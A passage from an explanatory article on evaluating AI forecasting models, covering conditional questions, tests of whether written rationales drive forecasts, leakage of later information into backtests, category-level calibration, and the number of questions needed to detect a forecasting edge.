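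One remedy is to ask the model for each term in the second formula and do the sum in code. *PROPHET* (2025) did this to estimate the effect of news events, on the grounds that language models are good at estimating associations but too weak to estimate effects directly. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested a similar method to Alexander. Ten yes-or-no background variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask a person to estimate, but a model can do it with little compute. The method still fails if the list of variables omits an important common cause, and Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

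There is little evidence on how well models perform. Alexander reports that when the institute tested models on conditional questions, about a year before his November 2026 article, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and they expected better measurements within a few months.

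Simulations can test both kinds of question, because an evaluator can reload a saved world and change one thing. In a June 2026 version of ForecastBench-Sim, Lee and colleagues switched a civilization's government to a republic. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts became much less accurate when the prompt included this change. When the prompt instead included a placebo "if" clause that changed nothing, they were about as accurate as before. In this small pilot, then, the model wasn't confused by the word "if", but it couldn't work out the consequences of the new government.

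The November version's vaccine questions also involve an intervention. The models' average error was three times as large when 25% of people received the vaccine as when 90% did. At 90% coverage, each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so the epidemic dies out and the answer is easy. At 25% coverage, the epidemic continues, and the model has to work out how much the vaccine slows it.

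### Whether the written reasons drive the number

Prophet Arena, a benchmark with questions from the prediction market Kalshi, rates models' reasoning as well as their accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, the paper that describes it, used a language model to grade rationales from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including how well the rationale combined the evidence into an argument and how well the forecast fitted that argument.

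| Model (2025) | Combining evidence | Fit with the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.14 | 3.97 | 0.184 |
| Grok 4 | 3.33 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.93 | 3.39 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.19 | 3.67 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.29 | 2.37 | 0.219 |

Apart from Llama, the models differed much less in how well they extracted evidence. GPT-5 and Gemini were both rated 3.66 for extraction but were almost a point apart on combining the evidence. This suggests that weighing evidence is harder for models than finding it. But there are only five models, and Gemini had the second-best rating for fit but the second-worst Brier score. When people graded 170 of the forecasts, their average ratings were within half a point of the language model's ratings, so small differences in the table mean little.

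A high rating for fit shows only that the forecast is consistent with the reasons. To find out whether the reasons affect the forecast, an evaluator has to change them. Suppose a model forecasts a 25% chance that the finance minister will leave, and its rationale cites 6 departures in 20 coalition crises. The evaluator changes the source document to show 2 departures and runs the model again. If the model uses the same method, the starting probability falls from 17% to 7% and the forecast from 25% to 11%.

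A model fails if its new rationale includes the base rate of 2 in 20 but the forecast stays near 25%, because the base rate then has little or no effect on the forecast. It also fails if the forecast falls but the drop is attributed in the rationale to something else. As a control, the evaluator should change a fact that wasn't used in the rationale, which should have no effect.

Altering a fact is a cleaner test than removing it, since the model may remember a deleted fact or find it in another article. Each version also needs several runs. When single attempts vary by 9 percentage points, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's did in one of Murphy's tests, ten runs of each version measure the difference to within about 8 points, which is enough to detect a fall from 25% to 11%.

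Direct evidence of this kind is scarce. In the closest test, Sarfati and colleagues removed articles, which sometimes changed a small model's forecast but not its written reasoning. The leading systems may do better or worse. Prophet Arena's ratings can't be used to answer the question because nobody altered the evidence.

Records of an agent's research can reveal errors that don't appear in its final rationale. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) traced agents' failures to three habits: trusting unofficial reports over newer official statements, following a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, and applying correct evidence to the wrong case. On about a quarter of the paper's questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%.

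### Keeping later information out

A backtest means little if the model can find the outcome. The design of FABench, Wang and colleagues' benchmark of 287 questions with a forecast date of 1 July 2026, shows how many ways the outcome can leak. A web page with an old address may contain new text, and an old article may appear beside recent headlines. Search engines write snippets when the search is run, not on the forecast date, and they may rank a page highly because later events made it important.

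FABench uses an archive of pages captured before the forecast date, plus a live search in which a language model screens each page for later information. The model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. It is given neither the question nor the answer, because a reviewer given the answer might remove a legitimate forecast for being correct. When Wang and colleagues repeated the review of 3,087 pages with more reasoning, they found 14 that had passed despite containing later information. At that rate, an agent that reads 20 screened pages has about a 9% chance of reading at least one such page, though the page may not concern its question.

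Leakage can also come from the model's memory. The evaluator can check for this by running the model without search. A surprisingly good score suggests that the outcomes were in its training data. In FABench, the best model without search had a Brier Index of 55, only 5 points better than always forecasting 50%, so there was no sign of such leakage.

### Calibration within categories

Overall calibration can hide a failure to use reference classes. Suppose a model forecasts 20% for each of 100 events involving central banks and 100 involving elections. If 5 of the first group and 35 of the second happen, the model looks perfectly calibrated because 20% of all the events happened. But it ignored the difference between the groups, which makes its Brier score 0.0225 worse than if it had forecast 5% for the first group and 35% for the second.

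An evaluator should compare the average forecast in each category with the share of events that happened. To test whether the model uses case evidence, the evaluator can compare forecasts within a category, for example by checking whether ministers with high forecasts left more often than ministers with low ones. Each group needs enough questions. With 20 questions and a true rate of 20%, the observed share will often be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

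The choice of baseline matters as much. The overall share of Yes outcomes is the easiest to beat. A model has to use something about the specific case to beat the base rate for its category. The crowd price is usually even harder to beat. But even a base rate can be hard to beat. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which leading models mostly did worse than the base rate on 300 Kalshi questions.

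### How many questions a small difference needs

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, define a forecaster's edge as the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's on the same questions. A forecaster who copies the price has an edge of exactly zero. They also work out how many questions it takes to detect an edge *α*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the edge if it is real:

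*n* = (2.49/*α*)² × 4*q*(1 − *q*) × (*b* − *f*)²

Here *q* is the probability of the event, *b* the market price and *f* the forecast. If *q* is 50% and the forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 percentage points, this is about 0.139/*α*².

| Edge in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Detecting an edge half as large takes four times as many questions. Wang and colleagues report that the leading agents on FABench matched the market on the 54 questions linked to Polymarket. By this formula, 54 questions are enough to reliably detect only an edge of about 0.05 or larger, so the agents could still be noticeably better or worse than the market.

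The formula assumes independent questions. If the questions come in groups of five about the same election or company, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the evaluator needs 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many questions. Detecting an edge of 0.02 then takes about 770 questions instead of 348.

The same formula works with a base rate in place of a market price. Suppose events have a true probability of 2%, and one model forecasts 2% while another forecasts 5%. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.0009, and detecting that difference takes about 540 independent questions, of which only about 11 will resolve Yes. In a simulation, 1,000 replays of a single world show that 5% was too high for that event. A controlled pair of prompts needs no outcomes, because the evaluator already knows the right answer. Ten runs of each prompt are enough to tell apart a model whose forecast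 moves from 21% to 56% and one whose forecast stays at 30%.
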